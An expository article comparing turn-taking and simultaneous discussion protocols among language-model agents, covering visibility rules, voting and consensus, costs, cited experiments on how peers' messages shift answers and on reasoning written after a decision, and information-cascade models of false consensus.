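# Sequential and Simultaneous Discussion among Language-Model Agents: Independent Opinions, Early Convergence and False Consensus

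## How language-model agents hold a discussion, and who sees what

A multi-agent discussion gives several instances of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the same question and lets them read and answer one another before the group settles on a result. Researchers took up the idea in 2023, mostly hoping that models would catch each other's mistakes in arithmetic, factual recall and the grading of texts. They usually call it "multi-agent debate", even when no agent has a side to defend. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 studies of it, 14 from 2023 and 70 from 2025. Agents speak one at a time in 42.4% of the designs, several speak at once in 47.0%, and 8.0% of the designs alternate between the two. Only a few of the studies compare the two arrangements.

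The choice determines how many of the group's opinions the agents form independently, and so how strong the group's final agreement is as evidence.

### Agents and messages

Becker (2024), in *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving*, describes agents as "prompted instances" of a language model. For a discussion, it is enough to define an agent as one language-model instance with its own prompt, which writes messages and reads those of others, though broader definitions include planning, memory and the use of tools. In 81.5% of the designs that Motger and colleagues examined, every participant in a debate runs on the same underlying model, so the participants differ only in their prompts and in some randomness in the output. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ChatEval*, built a panel of agents to judge which of two chatbot answers is better, and gave each agent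 a role such as critic, psychologist or member of the general public. The critic's prompt includes an instruction to question the judgement of the others.

One agent receives another's messages only through its prompt. A model normally keeps nothing between calls. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, tells them to send the full conversation with each request, though a trial feature can now store a thread for a few minutes. The guide adds that developers can write earlier turns themselves and put them under the model's name. To run a discussion, a program collects the messages, pastes them into the next prompt and asks for a continuation.

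ChatEval's prompt template starts with the question and the two competing answers, followed by the grading instructions, the line "Here is your discussion history:" with an empty slot beneath it, the agent's role, and a request to speak. The agent sees only the parts of the discussion that the program puts into that slot. In 86.1% of the designs in the review by Motger and colleagues, agents pass messages to each other word for word.

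In one round, every agent answers once. After some number of rounds, the group reaches a decision, commonly in one of three ways.

The simplest decision rule is a majority vote, used in 46.4% of the designs that have a formal rule. The program counts the agents' final answers and takes the most frequent. Some systems hold a separate ballot instead. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), every agent receives a numbered list of the group's solutions and is told to reply with a number only. In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, Kaesberg (2024) had agents discuss for three rounds and then vote, with a further round after each tie. If there was still no winner at the round limit, the first agent's solution stood.

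Under a consensus rule, agents keep talking until enough of them agree. Kaesberg required half, two thirds or all of the agents to agree, and had each agent state whether it agreed with the previous message. Becker required unanimity for the first five turns, accepted a majority after that, and ended the discussion after seven turns at the latest. Because these rules keep agents talking until they agree, a group's final agreement is less informative than it looks.

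The third option is a judge, usually one more agent, which reads what the others wrote and picks or composes the answer. Unlike a vote, a judge can side with a minority.

### The visibility rule

What separates the two main protocols is which messages an agent can read before it writes. Number the agents in speaking order, and let $m_{j,s}$ be the message of agent $j$ in round $s$. Under a simultaneous protocol, agent $i$ in round $t$ has access to

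$$\{\,m_{j,s} : s < t\,\},$$

that is, to everything from earlier rounds and nothing from the current one. Under a turn-taking protocol it has access to

$$\{\,m_{j,s} : s < t\,\} \;\cup\; \{\,m_{j,t} : j < i\,\},$$

which adds the messages of agents who have already spoken in the current round. *Think-Before-Speak* (2026), a paper on simulated social conversation, formalises the contrast in much the same way. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, ran both versions on 1,000 everyday quarrels from Reddit, with models assigning the blame. In their turn-taking version the *n*th model reads the *n* − 1 verdicts that precede its own in the round.

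*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the simultaneous form, illustrates it with a problem about a treasure chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. That makes 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems. One agent gets this right, while another tries different values for the number of rubies and arrives at 225. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, are given this problem and only A gets it wrong.

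With turn-taking, A answers 225 and shows its working. B's prompt contains the question followed by A's solution. B may notice A's mistake, or it may accept the answer. If B accepts it, C sees two matching answers, and nothing in C's prompt shows that only A tried to solve the problem from scratch.

When agents discuss in simultaneous rounds, each agent's first prompt contains only the question. Suppose A answers 225 while B and C each answer 595. In round two, every agent reads all three solutions, so A sees two that B and C wrote independently of each other and of A. Even if B and C had also been wrong, the group would still have three independent attempts on record.

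The version with a summariser begins in the same way. After round one, an extra model call condenses the three solutions into a summary, which replaces the originals in every agent's prompt. This keeps prompts short but makes the whole group depend on one summary. If it gives the totals but leaves out the working, no agent in round two can check where 225 came from. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) uses a variant in which agents receive only a summary of the previous round.

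The table lists what each agent's prompt contains besides the question.

| | Turn-taking | Simultaneous | Simultaneous with summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, round 1 | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| B, round 1 | A's answer | nothing | nothing |
| C, round 1 | A's and B's answers | nothing | nothing |
| A, round 2 | all round-1 answers | all round-1 answers | digest of round 1 |
| B, round 2 | the same, plus A's new answer | all round-1 answers | digest of round 1 |
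| C, round 2 | the same, plus A's and B's new answers | all round-1 answers | digest of round 1 |
| Blind answers in total | 1 | 3 | 3 |

A blind answer is one that an agent gives before seeing any other agent's answer. Turn-taking from the start yields only one blind answer, however large the group, while a simultaneous first round yields one per agent. Neither protocol produces any more after the first round. Later rounds may improve the answers, but by then the agents have seen one another's opinions, and making the second round simultaneous removes only the effect of speaking order within that round. Independence therefore depends almost entirely on the first round. A hybrid design that collects every agent's answer first and then lets the agents take turns has as many blind answers as a fully simultaneous one.

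Why count them? Because a majority vote corrects errors only if the voters do not all fail together. The classical statement is the Condorcet jury theorem, which *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) applies to a vote among three automatic classifiers. If each of $M$ independent voters picks the right one of two options with probability $p > 0.5$, the majority is right with probability

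$$P_{\text{maj}} = \sum_{k=\lceil M/2 \rceil}^{M} \binom{M}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{M-k}.$$

Three independent voters who are each right 70% of the time give a majority that is right 78.4% of the time, and five give 83.7%. If the second and third voters copy the first, the majority is right only 70% of the time, although the vote is always unanimous. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the assumptions of Condorcet's jury theorem, among them that neither other voters nor any external factor influences a voter. Hiding models' answers from each other is necessary for this independence but falls well short of guaranteeing it, since models may share the same misconceptions without any contact. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

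### Where the designs come from

In the procedure that Du and colleagues first circulated in 2023, each agent starts by solving the problem alone. The program then pastes the other agents' solutions into each agent's next prompt and asks for an updated answer. It repeats this for a set number of rounds and, if the agents still disagree at the end, takes the majority answer. To save money, the team mostly ran three agents for two rounds.

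The team varied the wording of the middle step to make debates shorter or longer. One version of the prompt asks for an update "based off the opinion of other agents", while another presents those opinions as "additional advice", which leaves an agent more room to rely on its own answer. The team also remarked that the agents were generally rather "agreeable". In the treasure-chest illustration, one agent first answers 225, then changes its answer to 560 in the second round, after combining part of its own interpretation with part of the other agent's, and to 595 in the third.

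ChatEval introduced names for three discussion schemes that many later papers use. In "one-by-one", agents speak in a fixed order and each sees the earlier messages in its history. In "simultaneous-talk", the program holds each round's messages and releases them to everyone when the round ends, which is intended to cancel the effect of speaking order. "Simultaneous-talk-with-summarizer" adds a summary of the messages. Chan and colleagues made one-by-one their default and found that all three schemes peaked at similar accuracy. Unlike Du's team, they never ask the agents to reach a consensus, and instead take a majority vote or average the agents' scores.

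The paper describes agents in simultaneous-talk as responding "asynchronously", meaning without each other's current messages. Its pseudocode for one-by-one passes each message only to the speaker and to agents later in the order, so the first speaker would never read anyone else's messages in any round. In the paper's sample dialogue, however, the first speaker replies to the others, which is surely the intended design. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025) adopts all three labels.

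A second family of names concerns who is connected to whom. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exchange-of-Thought*, proposed four layouts:

- Memory: every agent reads every other agent through a shared log.
- Report: one central agent reads all the others, and they read only the central one.
- Relay: the agents form a ring, and each reads its predecessor.
- Debate: agents on the lower level of a tree read each other, and a parent agent collects what they produce.

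In the original, all four pass on messages from the previous round, which makes them simultaneous. Becker and Kaesberg later ran the same four with agents speaking in turn. Kaesberg then added a fifth, "collective refinement", to restore a version in which every agent first answers alone and all receive the same information at the same time. So a reader who finds "memory" or "relay" in a paper's method section can tell which agents are connected, but not whether any of them answered before seeing the others' answers.

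### Running order and information order

A program can call agents one after another but reveal their messages at the same time. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, studied repeated two-player games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the agents exchange a non-binding sentence before each move. Their program prompts the first agent for its sentence, then the second, and shows each the other's sentence only after both have written. The second agent therefore gains no information from going later. The paper calls this "simultaneous in information".

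The code that Du and colleagues released works on the same principle. A loop goes through the agents one at a time. When it reaches the third agent in round two, the first two agents' new answers are already in memory, but the program fetches their round-one answers because its lookup index points to the previous round. If the index pointed to the latest message instead, the second round would become turn-taking. The loop, prompt wording and number of calls would stay the same, so a reader could not distinguish the two versions from a log of the calls alone.

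The example debate in the documentation of AgentScope, a software framework for building agent systems, looks similar but behaves differently. The program calls one debater and then the other inside a hub that broadcasts each reply to all participants. The broadcast makes this turn-taking, because the second debater has already received the first one's argument when its call begins. Inspecting the text of the prompts shows which protocol a system follows. From timing alone, one can safely infer only that agents generating their answers at the same moment cannot have read each other's.

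### Two meanings of "sequential rounds"

The phrase "sequential rounds" can describe either protocol. It may mean that rounds follow one another but agents can't see each other's current answers within a round, or that agents speak one after another within each round. "Round-robin" is also ambiguous. Sachdeva and van Nuenen use it for turn-taking, whereas *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) uses it for a ring of agents that first answer independently and then update simultaneously, each using its neighbour's previous answer.

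The ambiguity does harm when someone recommends sequential discussion to reduce mutual influence. Hiding the current answers gives the recommendation a basis when the discussion runs in successive rounds. But when agents speak one after another, the recommendation is backwards, since every speaker after the first starts with another agent's answer in its prompt.

From here on, "turn-taking protocol" means that agents answer one after another within a round, and each sees the answers already given in that round. This is also called "sequential", "round-robin" or "one-by-one". "Simultaneous protocol", also called "synchronous" or "parallel", means that agents answer without seeing each other's answers from the same round, whatever order the computer runs them in.

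## Why agents are made to speak in turn, and whether the transcript explains their decisions

Most arguments for turn-taking are that it keeps the discussion orderly. Designers expect it to keep replies coherent, prevent duplicate proposals and replies to outdated messages, and leave a record that a person can follow. It also takes little code. Another argument is that agents who speak in turn influence one another less and so form more independent opinions, but a simple check contradicts this.

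### The case for one speaker at a time

Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) survey how language-model agents communicate in *Beyond Self-Talk*. They describe a one-by-one scheme in which each agent answers only after taking in every earlier message. They write that this keeps the context clear, "significantly reducing misunderstandings", and suits tasks that call for methodical reasoning. They present the benefit as a property of the design and give no measurement of it. Their example is Chain-of-Agents, a system for texts too long to fit into one prompt, where each agent summarises the contributions so far and then adds its own. That task has to be done in sequence, but agents answering the same question do not need to take turns.

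Yan and colleagues are more specific about the drawbacks of simultaneous talk. Agents may reason from outdated messages, and their proposals often overlap or contradict each other, so designers need an extra step to resolve conflicts. For example, A might withdraw a mistake in round two while B, writing at the same moment, is still refuting it. Under turn-taking, B would have read the withdrawal and moved on. But B's answer is independent of A's latest message only because B hasn't seen it, so a designer can't fix the problem of outdated messages without losing that independence.

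Whether contradictory proposals are a problem depends on the task. In *Internet of Agents*, a survey of networks of agents that run on many machines and across organisations, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) write that such systems "require sequential speaking mechanisms" to manage conflicts and stay coherent. In the version they call polling, a coordinator asks the agents for their views one at a time "to reduce collisions". Taking turns makes sense when agents act on something they share. If two agents try to edit the same file, one has to go first, and Microsoft's *AI agent orchestration patterns*, a guide for software architects, advises against running agents at the same time when they can't reliably coordinate such changes. When the agents are only answering a question, the program stores their messages separately and nothing collides. Contradictory answers are then useful, because the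 designer can see that the agents disagree and can count the answers in a vote.

The promise of a traceable discussion comes mainly from the makers of software frameworks. In Microsoft's group chat pattern, all agents and any human participants write into "a single accumulating thread", which Microsoft says gives the pattern "transparency and auditability". The *GroupChat* documentation for AG2, another framework, describes the same arrangement, where a manager picks a speaker and broadcasts the speaker's message to everyone else. AG2's *Orchestration Patterns* presents the choice of rules for picking speakers as "control over the conversation flow".

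Turn-taking needs little code. Microsoft's documentation for its Agent Framework shows how to build a round-robin discussion from a ready-made component or from a two-statement Python function that looks up whose turn it is. Simultaneous rounds are hardly more difficult to code. In the program that Du and colleagues released, the two protocols differ by one index. But a designer who picks a ready-made group chat gets turn-taking without having chosen it. For agents that "should work completely independently", Microsoft recommends a different pattern, concurrent orchestration, in the same documentation. Confusingly, Microsoft uses the name "sequential orchestration" for a process in which agents pass work along rather than discuss it. In the guide's example, one agent picks a contract template, the next adapts the clauses, and two more check the result for compliance and risk.

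There is some evidence that replies become more coherent when agents speak in turn, but it supports only the narrower claim that agents should have to answer when addressed. *Who Speaks Next?* (2024) tested this rule, taken from research on human conversation, on agents playing murder mystery games. The rule significantly reduced breakdowns in the dialogue and improved the sharing of information. A fixed speaking order does not include this rule, and a simultaneous protocol could apply it one round later. The more coherent discussion was also not always thorough, as the agents spent so long speculating about a lipstick that they neither shared nor verified other facts of the case.

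*The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. Three small models forecast how world events would affect US inflation, over two rounds and in 100 matched runs. In one version, agents read what others had already written in the current round, while in another they read only the previous round. The share of turns that named another agent together with a word such as "agree" or "challenge" was 3.8 percentage points higher when agents could see the current round, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.069). Naming a peer is also weak evidence of coherence, since an agent can write "I agree with Agent B" and ignore everything B argued. The version that showed the current round also hid earlier rounds, which most turn-taking systems keep visible.

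### What it costs

Yan and colleagues point out that turn-taking causes a delay that grows in proportion to the number of turns, because each agent waits for all those before it. Suppose $n$ agents discuss for $R$ rounds and each takes time $\tau$ to write a message. A turn-taking discussion lasts about $nR\tau$, and a simultaneous one about $R\tau$ if the computers can run all the agents at once. With ten agents, three rounds and ten seconds per message, the turn-taking discussion takes about five minutes and the simultaneous one about 30 seconds.

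The reading also piles up. If every message stays in the thread, the agent that takes the $k$th turn reads $k-1$ messages, and the whole discussion requires

$$\frac{nR(nR-1)}{2}$$

readings of a message. A simultaneous discussion that keeps the full history requires $n^2R(R-1)/2$. For ten agents and three rounds, the totals are 435 and 300. Turn-taking adds $n(n-1)/2$ readings in each round, but under both protocols the load grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Most of it therefore comes from keeping everything, not from speaking in turn. If a simultaneous program passes on only the previous round, as Du's does, the total falls to 200. Microsoft advises developers to consider limiting group chats to three or fewer agents, for the different reason that larger groups are harder to control and may go on talking forever.

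The other drawback Yan and colleagues name is that an inaccuracy from one of the first agents enters every later step, and the discussion can drift away from its subject. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an invented manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" in a bar chart as "105K units". The purchasing agent orders material for 105,000, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. No agent checks whether the number is plausible, as a person probably would. These agents work as a production line, each taking the previous one's output as given. In a discussion, later speakers see the original question and can check the first answer, so there are more chances to catch the error.

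### The claim of less mutual influence

The effect of speaking in turn depends mostly on which messages each agent can see. Turn-taking shows each agent everything that a simultaneous protocol would, plus the messages already sent in the current round. In a first round among ten agents, this creates 45 opportunities for one agent's message to influence another agent, while the simultaneous protocol creates none. Speaking in turn only adds messages to an agent's prompt, so a protocol that needs to keep a message out has to hide it.

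Reid and colleagues note that pressure to conform can arise even without discussion, when agents vote and can see each other's votes. But a program can call agents one after another without exposing them to this pressure, as Lorè and colleagues do by holding back the players' messages.

In their passages on speaking order, neither Yan's team nor Wang's lists weaker influence between agents as a benefit of speaking in turn. Gu, Han and colleagues come closer in *Explain-Analyze-Generate*. They attribute the weak results of multi-agent debate on complex reasoning tasks to agents of limited ability, which can mislead their peers, and they propose a sequence instead. Explaining, analysing and generating an answer are separate roles in this sequence, so there are no rival answers for an agent to give in to. However, a later agent depends on the earlier ones more than it would in a debate.

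The claim of "mutual" influence could still be true if it means that each speaker is influenced by a known set of messages. Influence isn't literally mutual within one round of turn-taking, because A can sway B but B can't sway A until the next round. Even so, B's opinion is no longer separate from A's, which is a problem for anyone who wants three separate opinions. Turn-taking does make it easier to list what each agent had read when it wrote than if agents posted whenever they liked, but this advantage belongs to the argument about traceability.

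### What a log can show

A complete log of a turn-taking discussion shows what was in every speaker's prompt. Because a model normally keeps nothing between calls, an investigator can also rerun a turn with one message deleted and see whether the answer changes. The same checks are possible for a simultaneous discussion if the log records which messages went into which prompt. The turn-taking transcript is easier for a person to follow, because the messages appear in the order in which the agents read them. In a transcript of a simultaneous discussion, one message can follow another without being a reply to it.

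In a sample conversation from Microsoft's group chat documentation, a copywriting agent offers the slogan "Green Dreams, Zero Emissions" for an electric car. A reviewing agent finds it a little abstract and suggests "Pure Power, Zero Impact". The copywriter adopts the suggestion word for word, and the reviewer calls it excellent and approves it. A reader can tell from the transcript that the reviewer approved its own slogan, but not why the copywriter gave up the first one. The copywriter may have found the second slogan better or simply deferred to the reviewer, and its message would probably look much the same either way.

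### How a peer's message changes an answer

Finding out why an agent changed its answer requires intervening. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) does this with three small open models of 8 to 10 billion parameters (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B). Its 2,400 questions are split equally among knowledge and reasoning, values and moral judgement, and safety, which includes requests that a model should refuse. Of these questions, 1,700 have a reference answer. On the other 700, a change of answer counts as a sign of influence but not as an improvement or a mistake.

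Batra and colleagues use a procedure like Du's, in which three copies of one model first answer blind and then, in the main runs, revise their answers simultaneously over three rounds. They compare this with a reflection control, in which the agents reconsider for the same number of rounds without seeing what the others wrote. Models sometimes change their answers just because they are asked again, so the control shows how much of the change would have happened without discussion. As a group, the agents that discussed were at most slightly more accurate than a vote, and they made more unanimous errors than the agents that only reflected.

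The most telling experiment measured how early a changed answer became the model's most probable one. The team took the responses in which an agent had changed its answer, leaving out questions with numeric answers. They cut off the agent's written reasoning at various points from beginning to end, added the opening of a final answer, and checked which option the model then rated most probable. At the earliest point, the agent had read its peers' messages but had not written any reasoning of its own. The most probable option there already matched the answer the agent went on to write in 65.4% of the changes in debate on Qwen, 52.4% on Llama and 48.5% on Gemma. For changes under reflection, the figures were only 22.3%, 35.4% and 12.6%.

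When an agent changes its answer alone, it usually reaches the new answer while reasoning, but when it changes after reading others, the new answer is often there before the reasoning starts. The changes in the two conditions might have come from different questions, so the team also compared them on only the questions where both conditions had led to changes. The gap remained, at 40.9 percentage points on Qwen, 35.9 on Gemma and 15.6 on Llama.

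Batra and colleagues conclude that in many turns the reasoning "appears to elaborate a decision that has already been selected". Two checks on Qwen support this but show that the early decision can still be changed. Replacing the agent's reasoning with neutral filler of the same length (the sentence "Let me work through this carefully", repeated) hardly changed the result. Replacing it with reasoning the model had written about a different question cut the gap between debate and reflection from 43.0 points to 4.6. In practice, relevant reasoning seldom changes the early decision. Among agents that kept their previous answer, 97 to 99% already favoured it before writing anything, so few of them can have leaned towards a peer's answer and then reasoned their way back.

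A message in a transcript may carefully compare two solutions and end by accepting the other agent's. With these models, there is roughly an even chance or better that the agent would have given the same answer without the comparison. The message is therefore not a reliable account of why the agent changed its answer, though it may still be a good argument, which readers can check.

What in the peer's message does the work? To measure this, the team compared the probability of the peer's answer, $Y$, with that of the reader's own previous answer, $X$:

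$$m = \log p(Y) - \log p(X).$$

They then showed agents either only the final answers from their peers' messages or the reasoning without the line stating the final answer. On Qwen, the answers alone raised $m$ by 0.59, which multiplies the odds of $Y$ against $X$ by about 1.8. The reasoning raised it by 1.31, a factor of 3.7. The reasoning therefore accounts for 69% of the two effects combined on Qwen, and 60% on Gemma. This suggests that agents respond to more than how many peers chose each answer, which seems encouraging for debate. But part of the reasoning's effect may come from the answer itself, since a worked solution usually reveals its result even without the last line. The two effects also don't always sum to the effect of the whole message. On Llama, the whole message had an effect 0.69 larger than that sum.

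The reasoning an agent reads strongly affects its answer, but the reasoning it writes afterwards often has little effect.

How much a text influences the reader also depends on who appears to have written it. Each prompt has a slot labelled as the reader's own latest opinion. Batra and colleagues swapped the text in that slot with a peer's, without changing either, and the reader shifted towards the text now labelled as its own. Moving the slot elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect. In a separate experiment, the team described a peer as a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The table gives the resulting shifts in $m$.

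| What the team changed | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label: peer's text appears as the reader's own | 0.749 | 1.086 | 1.302 |
| Position of the reader's own slot | −0.019 | 0.024 | −0.032 |
| Track record: strong instead of poor | 0.560 | 0.876 | 1.905 |
| Status: professor instead of ordinary person | 0.077 | 0.011 | 0.793 |

A good track record outweighed a professorship on all three models, and a professor with a poor record was less persuasive than a peer with no description. These track records were invented and existed only as phrases in a prompt. A designer who gives agents roles such as "critic" or "psychologist", as ChatEval does, may therefore also be changing how much influence each agent has. Someone who audits the discussion needs the exact prompts, including the labels, because a transcript of who said what omits part of what caused the agents' decisions.

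Examining a model's internals helps explain its decisions, up to a point. Language models draw on earlier parts of a prompt mainly through attention, and the team blocked attention to the messages of disagreeing peers. This removed the peers' influence entirely on Llama and Gemma. On Qwen, a fifth of it remained, because most of that model's layers carry information forward in a running internal state that the block doesn't affect. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) applies a similar approach to models that play repeated games. It combines forced read-outs at intervals in the reasoning with a search of the model's internal activations for beliefs that never appear in the text. Irrational play often accompanied premature commitment to a hypothesis, and that commitment grew stronger over time. The paper studies a player facing an opponent rather than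 a group seeking an answer, but it gives another reason not to treat written reasoning as a complete account of a model's decision.

### From simultaneous rounds to turn-taking

Batra and colleagues used only simultaneous rounds, so their results apply only indirectly to turn-taking discussions. But a speaker in a turn-taking discussion also receives its peers' full messages in the prompt before it replies, and it would be surprising if the same models settled on an answer early in one case but not in the other.

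When agents take turns from the start, the second speaker might follow the first more readily than any agent in the study followed its peers, though Batra and colleagues didn't test this. In their experiments, every reader had already answered the question alone and had that answer in its prompt, whereas the second speaker has no earlier answer of its own. The swapping experiment suggests that text under a reader's own label makes it somewhat less likely to change its answer.

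The tiny effect of position doesn't show that speaking order is harmless. The team moved the reader's own slot before or after the peers' messages, but did not change who spoke first or how many answers an agent had seen before writing its first one. Taking turns would also change the messages themselves. The experiments on reasoning and labels took their material from the first debate round, in which the peers had written independently of each other. In a turn-taking discussion, the third speaker may read an answer from A followed by B's endorsement of it.

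It would be easy to test this directly by forcing each speaker to answer before it writes any reasoning, once with its predecessors' messages in the prompt and once without them. The researchers do not claim that the size of their effects carries over to other arrangements of agents, other tasks or longer discussions, and they did not test larger or closed models.

### Public statements and private answers

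A transcript also contains only what agents wrote for the others to read. In *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) looked for views that agents held in private. They assigned different nationalities to the agents in groups of five, all running on the now very old GPT-3.5-Turbo, and asked them questions from international opinion polls. Each agent answered alone before and after a discussion in which a manager chose the speaking order. Some agents adopted another view during the discussion, then returned to their original one afterwards. Baltaji and colleagues interpreted this as conformity under peer pressure, since a genuine change of opinion should have lasted.

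The paper's figures don't clearly show that agents changed their answers because of peer pressure. In groups that split three to one to one, about 24% of the agents that started out alone in their view gave their original answer again at the end. During the debate, these agents had voiced something different at an average rate of 0.64. The corresponding rate was even higher, 0.71, in groups that had agreed from the start, and peer pressure can hardly explain that because nobody in them held another view to conform to. The paper mentions occasional errors in the automatic summaries of what agents said, and GPT-3.5 may have been inconsistent. In those same unanimous groups, 29% of the agents ended with a different private answer. Across all the debates, 15.59% of the final private answers had appeared neither in the first answers nor in anything an agent said. A reflection control would have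 shown how much of this movement was noise.

The private answer is therefore not a definitive measure of an agent's opinion, but asking for it more often would help. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025), two agents exchange arguments for five rounds while the program separately asks for their opinions. It then removes the question from their context so that asking can't affect the rest of the discussion. In a turn-taking discussion, a designer could ask every agent such a question after every message to see when each one's opinion changed. This would reveal much more than the transcript alone, but would require one extra call per agent and turn.

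*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) records the private reasoning that agents write before they choose to attack or cooperate. In the three-player games, one model, Sonnet, cooperated for many rounds, and its actions alone would have suggested trust. Its private reasoning referred instead to the danger that the others would all turn on an attacker, and by the tenth round it described that round as a "natural focal point" for everyone to defect. When agents could message each other, their private reasoning turned to signalling, credibility and preserving trust. The paper treats these passages as a direct view of the arguments agents make to themselves. That seems too generous after the forced-answer experiments, because the model may also write its private reasoning after it has already made its choice.

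In a turn-taking discussion, only the first speaker answers without seeing anyone else's opinion. Baltaji's team found that even this agent often departed from its earlier private answer when it opened the debate. It had seen only the other participants' nationalities, and it changed its answer more often in groups whose private answers were more diverse. Part of this may again be noise, because the questions that divide a group are probably also those on which a single agent's answers vary. If the effect is real, hiding answers isn't quite enough to keep an opinion independent, and the prompt for an independent answer should not mention who the other participants are.

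## How early answers carry a turn-taking discussion

In a turn-taking discussion, everyone after the first speaker has an answer to copy. How much harm this does depends on how many later speakers repeat an early mistake. Economists modeled the same problem in people in two 1992 papers, one by Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. In both models, people choose one after another, see what earlier people chose, and can all make the same mistake even though each reasons flawlessly.

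Banerjee's agents look for a single correct number between 0 and 1, and some of them have no information. The other paper includes a simpler example with two options, which is easier to compare with a vote.

### The cascade model step by step

Suppose one of two options, X and Y, is right, and both are equally likely at the outset. Each agent receives a private signal, which is evidence that no other agent sees. The signal points to the right option with probability $p$, which is above one half, and to the wrong one with probability $q = 1 - p$. Signals err independently. The agents choose in a fixed order, and each sees all earlier choices but not the signals behind them. Since all signals are equally reliable, a signal for X cancels a signal for Y, so an agent that wants to be right can count the signals it knows of for each option and choose the one with more.

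A has only its own signal and follows it. Suppose A chooses X. If B's signal also points to X, B chooses X. If B's signal points to Y, the evidence is tied, and we can assume B follows its own signal. Either way, B's choice reveals B's signal to every later agent.

If A and B both chose X, C knows of two signals for X. Even if C's own signal points to Y, the count is two to one, so C chooses X. D sees three choices of X but can work out that C would have chosen X with either signal. D therefore learns nothing from C's choice and is in the same position as C was, as is every agent after D. This is an information cascade. From C onwards, agents copy earlier choices, and their choices no longer reveal their own evidence.

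If A and B chose differently, their signals cancel out and C starts afresh, as if it were the first to choose.

The agents can therefore be taken in pairs. Both members of a pair are right with probability $p^2$, which starts a correct cascade, and both are wrong with probability $q^2$, which starts a wrong one. With probability $2pq$ they disagree, and the next pair begins from nothing. If $W$ is the chance that the sequence eventually ends in a wrong cascade, then

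$$W = q^2 + 2pq\,W, \qquad\text{so}\qquad W = \frac{q^2}{1-2pq} = \frac{q^2}{p^2+q^2}.$$

The last step uses $p + q = 1$, which gives $1 - 2pq = p^2 + q^2$. When each signal is right 70% of the time, $W$ is 0.09/0.58, or 15.5%. The agents settle on the right option only 84.5% of the time, however many join the queue. On average, evidence from fewer than four agents affects the outcome.

In the 1992 paper by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, an undecided agent instead tosses a coin. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), gives the resulting chance of a correct cascade as $p(p+1)/[2(1-p+p^2)]$. For $p = 0.7$ that is 75.3%, which leaves 24.7% for wrong cascades. The coin toss makes wrong cascades more likely because B now copies A half the time when its own evidence points the other way, and C can't tell when this has happened.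 Later models often use the own-signal rule, which is more favourable to turn-taking, including those in *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) and *Observational Learning with a Budget* (2025).

The problem in either version is that agents see each other's choices but not the signals behind them. If they could see the signals, evidence would keep accumulating and later agents would almost certainly be right.

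### What unanimity is worth in sequence

The table compares agents who choose in sequence with agents who vote blind, when each agent's own signal is right 70% of the time.

| | In sequence | Blind vote |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents: majority is right | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Three agents: all agree | 58.0% | 37.0% |
| Three agents: all agree on the wrong option | 9.0% | 2.7% |
| Three agents: a unanimous verdict is right | 84.5% | 92.7% |
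| Nine agents: majority is right | 84.0% | 90.1% |
| Nine agents: all agree | 58.0% | 4.0% |
| Nine agents: a unanimous verdict is right | 84.5% | 99.95% |

With three agents, the majority is right equally often in both columns, because C ignores its own signal only when A and B already agree, and those two form a majority whatever C does. The group that chooses in sequence is unanimous more often, but its unanimity is less reliable. Wrong unanimity, where all agents end with the same incorrect answer, is more than three times as common. A developer who measured only accuracy would miss these differences.

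With nine agents, accuracy suffers too. The sequence gets the right majority if one of the first four pairs starts a correct cascade, or if all four pairs split and the ninth agent is right:

$$0.49\,(1 + 0.42 + 0.42^2 + 0.42^3) + 0.42^4 \times 0.7 = 0.840.$$

Adding six agents raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points when agents answered in sequence and by 11.7 when they voted blind. Nine blind agents rarely all agree, but when they do, they are wrong in about one in 2,000 such cases. Nine agents who agree in sequence are wrong about as often as two blind agents who agree, because the first two signals alone determined all nine answers.

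The order of the evidence also matters. If the first two signals point to X and the next two to Y, everyone chooses X, but everyone would choose Y if the same four signals arrived in the opposite order.

Bikhchandani and colleagues show that letting the best-informed agent go first can make the group less accurate. Suppose A's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. A's evidence is slightly better than B's, so B follows A whatever its own signal. C therefore learns nothing from B and follows A too. The whole group is then right 71% of the time, against 84.5% for a long sequence of equally informed agents. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and that some US Navy courts still do something similar. Letting the best-informed agent go first can still work well if it is much better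 than the rest, since a group that follows an agent that is always right will also always be right.

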